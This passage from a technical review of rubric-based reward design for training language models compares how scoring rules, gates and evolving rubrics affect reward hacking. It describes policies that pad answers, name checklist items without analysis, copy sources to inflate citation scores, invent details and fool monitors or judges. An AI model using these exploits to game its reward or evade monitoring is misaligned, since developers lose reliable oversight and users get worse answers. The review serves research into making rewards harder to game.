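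### Equal weights and unequal influence

R gives each criterion a third of the weight, but one criterion can still affect the total more than another. Suppose the verifier's groundedness scores average 0.9 for well-grounded answers and 0.1 for badly grounded ones, while its specificity scores average 0.6 for specific answers and 0.4 for vague ones. Groundedness then changes the total four times as much as specificity does.

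Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this gap between good and bad answers a criterion's reward gain. When they used the true labels to rescale each criterion so that all the gains were equal, the rankings got worse with Mistral-7B as the judge. The share of answer groups in entirely the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another.

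One reason is that when the judge barely separates good answers from bad ones on a criterion, stretching that criterion's scores also stretches the judge's noise. Fan and colleagues got better rankings by limiting how far apart two answers' scores could be on any one criterion, so that a single extreme score was less likely to decide the result.

GRPO adds its own distortion when it standardises the total. Suppose a group has two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns no rewards, the other gets the same boost whether it earns one or both. *GDPO* (2026) standardises each reward separately before adding them, which distinguishes the two cases. For R, a side effect would be that a criterion on which the answers hardly differ would influence the update as much as one on which they differ widely.

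### The cost of products and vetoes

One wrong verdict can reduce a product to zero, so the careful answer would lose its whole score to a false alarm about A. Products also make rewards sparse when the verdicts are yes or no. Suppose each answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of three criteria. It meets all three one time in eight, so in about a third of groups of eight answers, all eight score zero and GRPO gets no training signal. With a sum, all eight would get the same score in fewer than one group in a thousand.

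Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, tested a related rule in training. Some criteria make sense only if another one holds. Credit for good use of evidence, for example, means little if the facts are wrong. They mapped these dependencies within each rubric and compared three rules. The plain sum ignores them. A hard gate gives a criterion no credit when the one it depends on fails. A soft gate multiplies the credit by

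q + (1 − q) × λ

where q is the estimated probability that the condition holds and λ is the share of the credit that survives if it doesn't. They set λ to 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a criterion that applies only under certain conditions. The table gives the average scores of the trained policies on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
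|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Soft gate | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than ignoring the dependencies. Lv and colleagues suggest that noisy verdicts led it to discard credit that answers had earned. On human-labelled cases, the hard gate kept only 23% of the credit due, while the soft gate kept 65%. Multiplication itself doesn't seem to be the problem, since multiplying the soft factors scored 72.6 when a criterion depended on several others, compared with 69.4 for averaging them.

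A soft gate in R could make the specificity score depend on groundedness. With λ = 0.2, S becomes S × (G + 0.2 × (1 − G)). This lowers the careful answer's score from 0.867 to 0.824 and the half-invented answer's from 0.833 to 0.700. The vague answer stays at 0.733, so it now ranks above the half-invented one. This example is only arithmetic, and Lv and colleagues didn't train a policy on these two criteria.

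A veto is a narrower kind of gate that cancels the sum when the answer commits a particular fault. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train a model that answers questions about images. Each rubric has about seven criteria, some of which describe pitfalls, such as a likely hallucination. Half of the reward depends on the final answer and half on the positive criteria. If the verifier confirms that an answer has fallen into a pitfall, it loses the whole reward. A failed or unreadable verdict doesn't count as confirmation, so technical errors don't trigger the veto.

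A faultless answer can still lose its whole score if the verifier makes a mistake. If each answer is checked against two pitfall criteria and the verifier wrongly reports each pitfall 5% of the time, this happens to nearly 10% of faultless answers. In V-Rubrics, the verifier reads the criterion and the answer but never sees the image, so a mistake in the written criterion can also make a correct answer lose its whole score.

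Adding the rubric to a reward for correct final answers raised the average benchmark score from 66.3 to 68.0. But Tian and colleagues didn't compare versions with and without the veto, so the veto's contribution is unknown.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate because a sum makes gains "mutually compensatory", meaning that a high score on one criterion can make up for failure on another. With the gate, an answer scores zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The method beat training on exact answer checks by 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 visual benchmarks, but it also changed the criteria, the verifier and the scaling of scores, so the improvement can't be credited to the gate alone.

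### ProRubric and the sum's effect on medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about compensation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, each with a rubric of about 30 criteria, and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, which resemble the ones used in training. Appropriateness is its score on the physician-written consensus criteria, which were never used in training. One of these is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both measures, and the researchers trained each version three times.

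Training on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. One criterion is that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

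The researchers attribute this to summing, which ignores how hard each criterion is to meet. A reminder to drink water can earn as much reward as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care, and it is much easier to write. Before training the model, they tested this by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how each edit changed the reward. The second column of figures uses the same criteria, word for word, in groups that count only if every criterion in the group is met. ProRubric, the researchers' method, also rewrites the groups.

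| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Judging by these figures, removing an answer's key advice and naming one checklist item could raise its score under the sum by about six points. Grouping removed the gain from naming an item. But all three rewards deducted very little for missing advice, and even under ProRubric the deduction only equaled the gain from naming an item.

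ProRubric has a language model sort the criteria once, before training, into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. The model rewrites each group as a short paragraph, and the verifier gives one verdict per group. If a group passes only when all its criteria are met, and the criteria are independent, improving on one raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance that the others are met. With three other criteria that each have a 50% chance of being met, the policy gains an eighth of what it would gain if they were certain to be met. At 90% each, it gains 73%.

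Each paragraph also has a failure clause, which names something that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. In one example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original 32 criteria became four groups, and the group about recognising an emergency fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. The reward is still a sum across groups, so a policy can make up for failing one group by passing another.

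| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Sum, more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Sum, strong penalty for drifting from the original model | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
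| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 | 10,600 |

ProRubric did better than the sum on both measures, but it recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the sum had lost. It remained well below the untrained model, and its answers were still three times as long.

The controls make several other explanations less likely. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this control alone doesn't rule out length as the cause. Stronger evidence against length is that the policy trained on one overall rating wrote much longer answers than the length-limited policy and scored nearly ten points higher. The strong drift penalty restored most of the appropriateness,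 but mainly by preventing the policy from learning. Weaker penalties left appropriateness between 25 and 28.

GPT-5.6-luna and DeepSeek ranked 11 models in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.84), but the size of the effect depended on the judge. With a judge from the same family as the one used in training, the loss was only 8.2 points. When DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna compared whole answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum. DeepSeek preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's in about two-thirds of decided pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%. No clinicians judged the answers, and on HealthBench's test cases DeepSeek agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another.

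The results also don't show that a strict "all must hold" rule is best. A single overall rating based on the original checklist did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version that gave partial credit for each group, at 36.3. Putting the whole rubric into one group gave 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5, and about two-thirds of the training groups had identical rewards. None of the better versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results from one overall rating.

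Ordinary fine-tuning did better still on appropriateness. The researchers trained the same model to imitate a published set of answers, each the best of six by rubric score. It scored 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained model, and its coverage was about equal to ProRubric's. But it lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a medical exam, while ProRubric lost almost nothing. A rubric score can therefore be a good way to pick training examples even when training directly on it does harm.

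### FORK: precision and recall

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, attribute the same kind of failure to rewards that measure only rubric coverage. Coverage works like recall (the share of the wanted content that an answer includes) and doesn't measure precision (the share of the answer that is worth including). Their reward, FORK, measures both recall and precision.

A language model first splits the answer into sentences and matches them to the rubric's criteria. Each criterion has one credit, which it divides equally among the sentences that help to meet it. If three sentences all advise seeing a doctor, each gets a third of a credit, so repetition earns little. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the model sets. The model also judges whether each sentence is factually correct. Precision is the share of sentences that are both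 necessary and correct. The reward is

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, the F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two values. For an answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. A β above 1 gives more weight to recall.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts, using this reward and several alternatives. A win means that GPT-5.4, without seeing the rubric, judged the trained model's answer better than the untrained model's.

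| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Wins | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, plus two generic criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Coverage, more weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Coverage, with new criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
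| Generic criteria checked sentence by sentence, harmonic mean with coverage | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK won 68.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the strongest coverage reward, an earlier method that keeps adding criteria during training. Plain coverage won 3.1%. With β = 1.25, FORK also raised the share of absence-based criteria met from 40.4% to 42.9%, whereas plain coverage lowered it to 37.2%.

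The version with two generic criteria comes closest to R. The first criterion requires every part of the response to be needed, which overlaps with the relevance part of specificity. The second requires that "every claim is correct and supported", which overlaps with groundedness, although the grader judged correctness without a stated body of evidence. Adding both to the list as extra items barely helped. Checking the same two qualities in every sentence, and combining the result with coverage by a harmonic mean, raised the win rate from 4.3% to 44.0%.

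Giving more weight to absence-based criteria is the nearest equivalent to strengthening the adversarial term, and it also made little difference. The policy won slightly more often, but precision fell by about a point. On HealthBench it won 6.3% of comparisons, below the 7.1% for plain coverage. Reweighting can only strengthen criteria that the rubric already contains, and it also failed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

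The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. The main comparison used the judge prompt from Mahmoud and colleagues, which favours short, accurate answers, as FORK does. With a different judge prompt, FORK and the sentence-by-sentence generic criteria nearly tied, at 84.8% and 84.6%. The win rate of another variant, which used precision criteria written for each prompt before training, rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. FORK did well under both judge prompts, but the order of the methods below it isn't reliable. No human evaluators compared the answers.

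### Missing criteria, missing precision or compensation

The three explanations overlap. Precision is itself a missing criterion, although FORK measures it sentence by sentence, and a harmonic mean limits how much a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. The experiments can still help show how much each explanation matters.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* allows the cleanest comparison, because the researchers also tried adding one criterion to every medical rubric. The criterion required answers to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

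| Change to the weighted sum | Appropriateness | Points recovered, out of 28.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | – |
| Added criterion | 34.2 | 8.2 |
| One overall rating | 36.7 | 10.7 |
| Both | 44.1 | 18.1 |

Adding the criterion and replacing the sum each recovered about a third of the loss. Doing both recovered almost as much as the two separate gains added together, so the changes seem to fix largely different problems, but more than a third of the loss remained. The added criterion may have helped more than most would, because it requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria used in the test.

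The two generic criteria in the FORK experiments helped much less, perhaps partly because they carried less weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave its new criterion the weight of an average ProRubric group, between a sixth and a third of the total. An ordinary item in a list of 30 would count for far less. The wording may matter too. Almost any long answer contains at least one unnecessary sentence, so a criterion that requires every part to be necessary would fail nearly all of them and give GRPO nothing to compare. Checking each sentence separately gives a graded score instead.

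Measuring precision seems to discourage padding more than using the harmonic mean does. When Ryu and colleagues replaced FORK's harmonic mean with a plain average, precision rose from 53.2% to 55.3%, but recall fell from 32.5% to 26.2%. They concluded that high precision had compensated for low recall during training. That is probably part of the explanation, but the policy trained on the plain average also scored lower on that average (40.8% against 42.9%), so it hadn't just found a better trade-off. The harmonic mean may also have been easier to learn from.

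Compensation also can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of sum had different effects in different fields. On a separate set of four general criteria, training on a sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The medical rubrics gave the most credit for naming things without analysing them, which fits the idea that a sum does most harm when some of its criteria are easy to meet. In science, changing only the aggregation recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

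Wording also mattered in the experiments on gates. When Lv and colleagues wrote each dependency into the text of the criterion and kept the plain sum, the average score rose from 66.5 to 70.2. With their soft gate, it reached 73.3, so rewording alone achieved more than half of the improvement.

R checks claims one by one, so it already measures something close to precision. Its main risk from compensation is that a high score for groundedness (G) can offset a low score for specificity (S), or the reverse. Multiplying the two scores or using a soft gate would make that trade less attractive. But R has no counterpart to recall, so an output with a single safe claim could still earn full marks under any of these rules.

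## Ways to make a rubric harder to game

A better scoring formula can't deduct marks for a fault that no criterion covers, so researchers have also tried to fix the criteria, either before or during training. Two other ideas are to leave out part of the rubric at random and to replace some of the verifier's judgements with a program.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward's mistakes do the most harm among the answers it scores highest. They start from a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The policy that does best under such a reward multiplies the original probability of each answer by

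exp(score / β)

and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A smaller β means a weaker drift penalty. With β = 0.1, the multiplier for an answer that scores 1.0 is about 148 times the multiplier for one that scores 0.5.

If the original model's answers range evenly in true quality from 0 to 1, training with perfect scores and β = 0.1 would give the policy an average quality of 0.90. Reversing the ranking of the worse half of the answers would lower this average by only 0.002, but reversing the better half would lower it to 0.60. Zhang and colleagues calculate that ranking just the top 10% correctly gives nearly the best possible result once training has moved the policy a moderate distance. Their idealised model assumes that answers of equal quality always get equal scores.

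To refine a rubric in this region, they collect answers from models stronger than the policy. In each round, they score these answers with the current rubric, and GPT-4.1 uses the differences between the top two to add criteria or make existing ones more precise. In one medical case, two excellent answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about the need for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

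The method was tested by training Qwen3-8B-Base and having GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version of the same model. The good pairs of answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the excellent pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column shows how often the rubric and GPT-4.1 preferred the same answer when both answers were strong.

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Wins on health questions | HealthBench score | Agreement on strong answers |
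|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% |
| One excellent pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% |
| Four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% |
| Four excellent pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% |

Ties count as errors in the last column, which helps explain why even the best rubrics matched GPT-4.1's judgments less than half the time. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write the rubrics so that a mismatch between the rubric writer and the judge couldn't affect the results, but this makes the win rates less independent. The HealthBench scores, which use physicians' criteria, show a similar pattern.

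In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse. Those trained on the most refined rubrics got worse much later. The refinements may contribute to this later decline, because many of them reward including something, and such criteria encouraged padding in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Only 6.6% of the refinements introduced penalties or prohibitions, and these came more often from the good pairs than from the excellent ones.

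The formula weights answers by their score, regardless of their true quality. A bad answer that gets full marks therefore does at least as much damage as ranking two excellent answers in the wrong order. Comparing excellent answers is unlikely to reveal that scoring error.

### Attacking the rubric before training

One way to test a rubric is to deliberately write bad answers that get full marks. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

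In the RubricArmor system, an attacker model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task, and names the defect. The attack counts only if the verifier gives the answer full marks and a judge, who sees neither the rubric nor the scores, confirms that the defect is real and serious. A repair model then makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this failure and similar ones. The system keeps the change if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. It runs for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row bring no change.

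Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers where one answer was known to be better. On average, the initial rubrics picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, rubrics made with the *Chasing the Tail* method did so 74.0% of the time, and RubricArmor's did so 77.1% of the time. Accuracy was lower when RubricArmor's attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer (71.7%), or when it wrote an answer that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect (72.8%). The rubrics grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on JudgeBench, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than a longer list.

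The gain depends on the model that writes and repairs the rubric. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1, which had written much better rubrics to begin with.

The team also trained three small Qwen models on rubrics for 2,000 real chatbot queries. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, was slightly higher with *Chasing the Tail* rubrics (40.0%) than with RubricArmor's (39.6%). After a correction for length, RubricArmor led by 33.6% to 31.9%, which suggests that the model trained on its rubrics relied less on long answers. Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since they didn't measure exploitation during training. A single model served as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer,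 so any defect it can't detect will survive every round.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, include a similar attack in a longer procedure for writing rubrics. A model drafts five rubrics, and the system keeps the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. It then adds criteria from the other drafts and from any instructions in the prompt that the rubric missed. Next, a model writes the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion. A reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists the answer's defects, and the system turns them into criteria. It does the same with an answer meant to be excellent, to find omissions. Finally, it removes criteria that the weaker model meets clearly more often than the stronger one, and any that an evasive answer could meet.

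The main test was whether the generated rubrics ranked eight models' answers in the same order as expert-written rubrics did. Averaged over four benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.364 for the chosen draft and 0.362 after the first two additions. It rose to 0.388 after the step with the weak answer, the largest single gain, and to 0.408 after pruning. A second round raised it to 0.428, against 0.393 for a version of Shen and colleagues' method. Agreement with human preferences was 59.8%, against 59.3% for the next best method, a difference well within the margin of error.

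Tkachenko and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on HealthBench prompts, once with each method's rubrics. The Rubricon policy scored 0.739 against the physicians' criteria on 500 new prompts, and the other policy scored 0.708. The lead was about 0.03 with each of three verifiers. The experiment compares two kinds of generated rubric, so it doesn't show how close either comes to training on the physicians' rubrics.

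### Criteria that invented details can satisfy

Some criteria encourage fabrication. Suppose a rubric requires an answer to state how many patients dropped out of the blood-pressure trial, but the supplied report doesn't include that number. A verifier that checks only whether a number is present will reward an invented one and penalise an honest answer that says the figure is missing.

Rubricon requires any specific content that a new criterion demands, such as a number, name, quotation or citation, to appear in the prompt, follow from it by ordinary reasoning, or be common knowledge. Otherwise, Tkachenko and colleagues tell the model to drop the criterion or reword it so that the correct behaviour also passes. The dropout criterion, for example, could accept either the reported figure or a statement that the report gives none. A verifier for R could apply the same rule to S by counting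 a precise statement about missing evidence as specific.

The pruning stage partly conflicts with this rule. It flags criteria that reward statements like "data unavailable" over reasonable assumptions, so it could delete the reworded dropout criterion. It also flags most criteria about what an answer should not do (its example is "Does not fabricate data"), because an answer that says nothing meets them. It makes exceptions for necessary safety rules and for cases where a negative is the only sensible test, but it usually removes terms like 1 − A.

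In one example, a user asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough for a friend whose throat is swelling after eating peanuts. Pruning removed seven criteria, including one against inventing the friend's medical history, and raised the rubric's correlation with the physicians' ranking of eight answers from 0.42 to 0.93. Tkachenko and colleagues note that every sample answer met three of the deleted criteria, so those three could not help rank the answers. But a policy in training may start to write answers unlike any in the sample, and the pruned rubric has no rule against inventing a medical history.

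### Criteria that change during training

Adding criteria as the policy changes removes the need to predict its faults. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* by comparing answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version. At each step, a model compares eight pairs of answers for each prompt and writes criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover. It then removes duplicates, which usually leaves about eight new criteria, and adds these to the human-written rubric before scoring.

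All the new criteria have positive weights, so they phrase faults as things to avoid, as in R. For example, one criterion is "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration."

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing ones. This assumes that the verifier judges correctly and that each new criterion is part of true quality, since a mistaken criterion adds its own error.

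They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four versions of the rubric:

| Rubric | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, corrected for length | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written criteria only | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Plus a fixed set of general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| Plus new criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Plus new criteria from pairs of answers | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

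The new criteria raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points, but by only 2.4 points after correcting for length. A fixed set of general requirements did almost as well on the corrected measure. The experiments on FORK also showed that adding criteria doesn't necessarily stop padding.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write reports with citations, using rubrics that change during training. Before training, a model runs searches for each question and writes initial criteria based on what it finds, and these criteria stay in place throughout. At each training step, the rubric writer reads all the answers to a question from the model being trained, along with the search results behind them, and adds criteria for new strengths and faults.

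One such fault was copying retrieved text word for word, which makes citations look very accurate. Suppose a rubric's positive weights total 4, and an honest report earns 2.8 while a copied one earns 3.2. The honest report then scores 0.70 and the copied one 0.80, so training favours copying. If the rubric writer notices and adds a criterion against copying with a weight of −1, the copied report's score falls to 0.55 and training discourages copying. In a demonstration with a single question, which asked for a survey paper, some answers contained stray Python code. The code became less common after the rubric writer added criteria against it.

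Basing criteria on search results makes them more concrete. Of the criteria written without a search, 22% named specific content, compared with 56% of the initial search-based criteria and 52% of those added later. Shao and colleagues also trained with several fixed rubrics for 500 steps. The average benchmark score was 54.7 before training. It rose to 54.8 with a single general standard for all questions, 55.6 with criteria written without a search and 56.7 with search-based criteria. As in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, criteria shared by every question, like R's, did worse than question-specific ones. In a longer run, letting the rubric change raised the score by as much as 2 points.

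### How a changing rubric can drift

DR Tulu controls the size of the rubric by deleting any added criterion on which all the answers score the same. This saves computation, but it also deletes penalties that have worked. For example, once no answer copies its sources, all the answers score the same on the criterion against copying, so it is deleted. If copying returns, training can reward it until the rubric writer adds a criterion against it again.

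The system then keeps the remaining criteria whose scores vary most, which aren't always the most important ones. If four of eight answers use headings, a yes-or-no criterion about headings has a standard deviation of 0.50. If one of the eight gives dangerous advice, the criterion against it has a standard deviation of 0.33. When space is short and the weights are equal, the system keeps the criterion about headings over the one about dangerous advice.

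The risk of drift is greater when the policy writes its own criteria, as it does in Guan, Hu and colleagues' *EvoRubric* (2026). For each question, the policy writes eight answers and then four sets of criteria for judging them. A frozen copy of the original model rejects criteria that are wrong, unsupported or redundant, and a separate frozen model does the scoring. The policy's reward for writing criteria depends on how many are valid, how many distinguish between the answers, and how closely each set's scores agree with those of the other sets. Giving its own answers high marks doesn't increase this reward, which removes the most obvious incentive to cheat. But the same policy writes all four sets, so if it has become biased toward long answers, the sets may agree because they share that bias.

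Guan and colleagues compared EvoRubric with two alternatives on five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science, using three training runs for each:

| Training rubric | Average, 8B model | Average, 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 48.3 | 54.5 |
| Fixed | 52.9 | 59.1 |
| Changing, written by a separate untrained model | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| EvoRubric | 56.3 | 61.1 |

A changing rubric was hardly better than a fixed one when a separate untrained model wrote the criteria, so changing the rubric isn't enough on its own. When the researchers stopped training the policy to write better criteria but kept everything else the same, its HealthBench score fell by 3.6 points.

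All three systems keep some criteria fixed to limit drift, but in EvoRubric the changing criteria can contribute as much to the reward as the fixed ones. The changing criteria also make the training score hard to interpret, because a policy can improve while its score falls if the new criteria are harder. Tracking the score on the fixed criteria alone avoids this problem.

### Leaving out criteria and checking answers with a program

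Rubric Dropout, a method from 2026, removes a random selection of criteria at each training step without changing the criteria themselves. Yang and colleagues intend this to keep the policy from ever training on the same rubric twice.

Randomly dropping criteria appears to offer limited protection. Suppose each step drops one of R's three terms at random and averages the other two. An answer with perfect groundedness and specificity that flatters the verifier has G = 1, S = 1 and A = 1. It scores 0.5 when G or S is dropped and 1 when the penalty is dropped, for an average of 0.667, the same as its score under the full formula. A trick that works under the full rubric therefore still works on average. Any protection has to come from the variation between steps, which might stop the policy from relying on one combination of criteria.

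A program can replace the model as judge on some criteria. In RLR3 (*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*), Yu and colleagues have a model extract the answer and a program compare it with a target the model can't see. If the target is 61 dropouts and the model extracts 62, the program rejects the answer, however persuasive the surrounding text. A model that saw the target might accept 62 as close enough or read 61 into a vague sentence.

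A policy could still game the extraction step by listing several figures, since the model might pick the right one. The method also needs a known target, so a program could check dates, doses and patient numbers for G, but not whether a passage is misleading. As with RLR3's gate, it is unclear how much this step contributes on its own.

### When a monitor becomes part of the reward

In August 2026 the writer Beren objected to adding more and more safeguards. Once a monitor affects the reward, it becomes part of the reward, and training then favours answers that also fool the monitor.

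Policies got past Wong and colleagues' monitors in most runs, and each repair to Ji and colleagues' medical reward led to another shortcut. In *Chasing the Tail*, better rubrics delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training rewards didn't always do best on outside benchmarks, and they suspect that some had learned what the training judge scores highly.

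An exploitable safeguard can still be useful. The rubrics in these studies improved scores on tests not used in training, and a policy has to produce an output that exploits a weakness before training can reinforce it. Wong and colleagues' experiments with simulated monitors suggest that consistent errors are easier to exploit than random ones, so a safeguard helps most if it removes consistent errors. A program that compares two numbers makes few of them, but a second language model may make many of the same ones as the first.

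The objection also applies less to safeguards used only before training. The policy can't learn to fool RubricArmor's attacker or quality judge, because neither scores its answers, though it can still exploit any weakness they missed. Checks that never enter the reward, such as the self-internalization gap, are also under less optimization pressure. A developer who uses such a check to choose among saved copies of a model may pick one that happens to do well on it, but this selection exerts much less pressure than training the policy to raise the result.

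The evidence for these remedies also depends on a judge that can be fooled. GPT-4.1 judged the trained models for both *Chasing the Tail* and RubricArmor, and the judge-fooling text in Liu and colleagues' study also worked on GPT-4.1.

| Method | Judge of the trained models | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|
| *Chasing the Tail* | GPT-4.1 for the win rates | Experts wrote the rubrics for two benchmarks |
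| RubricArmor | GPT-4.1 | Physicians wrote the criteria for one extra test |
| Rubricon | Three models, separately | Physicians wrote the test criteria; people's preferences tested the rubrics |
| OnlineRubrics (Rezaei and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro on the researchers' own test sets | People wrote the rubrics and graded answers to help choose the verifier |
| DR Tulu | Language models | People wrote or checked the benchmark rubrics |
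| EvoRubric | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | People audited the criteria and compared answers blind |

Only Guan and colleagues had people compare the trained models' answers directly. In the other studies, people mostly supplied the criteria and a model decided whether an answer met them. This can reveal criteria missing from the training rubric, but it protects much less against an answer that misleads the model into marking an unmet criterion as met.
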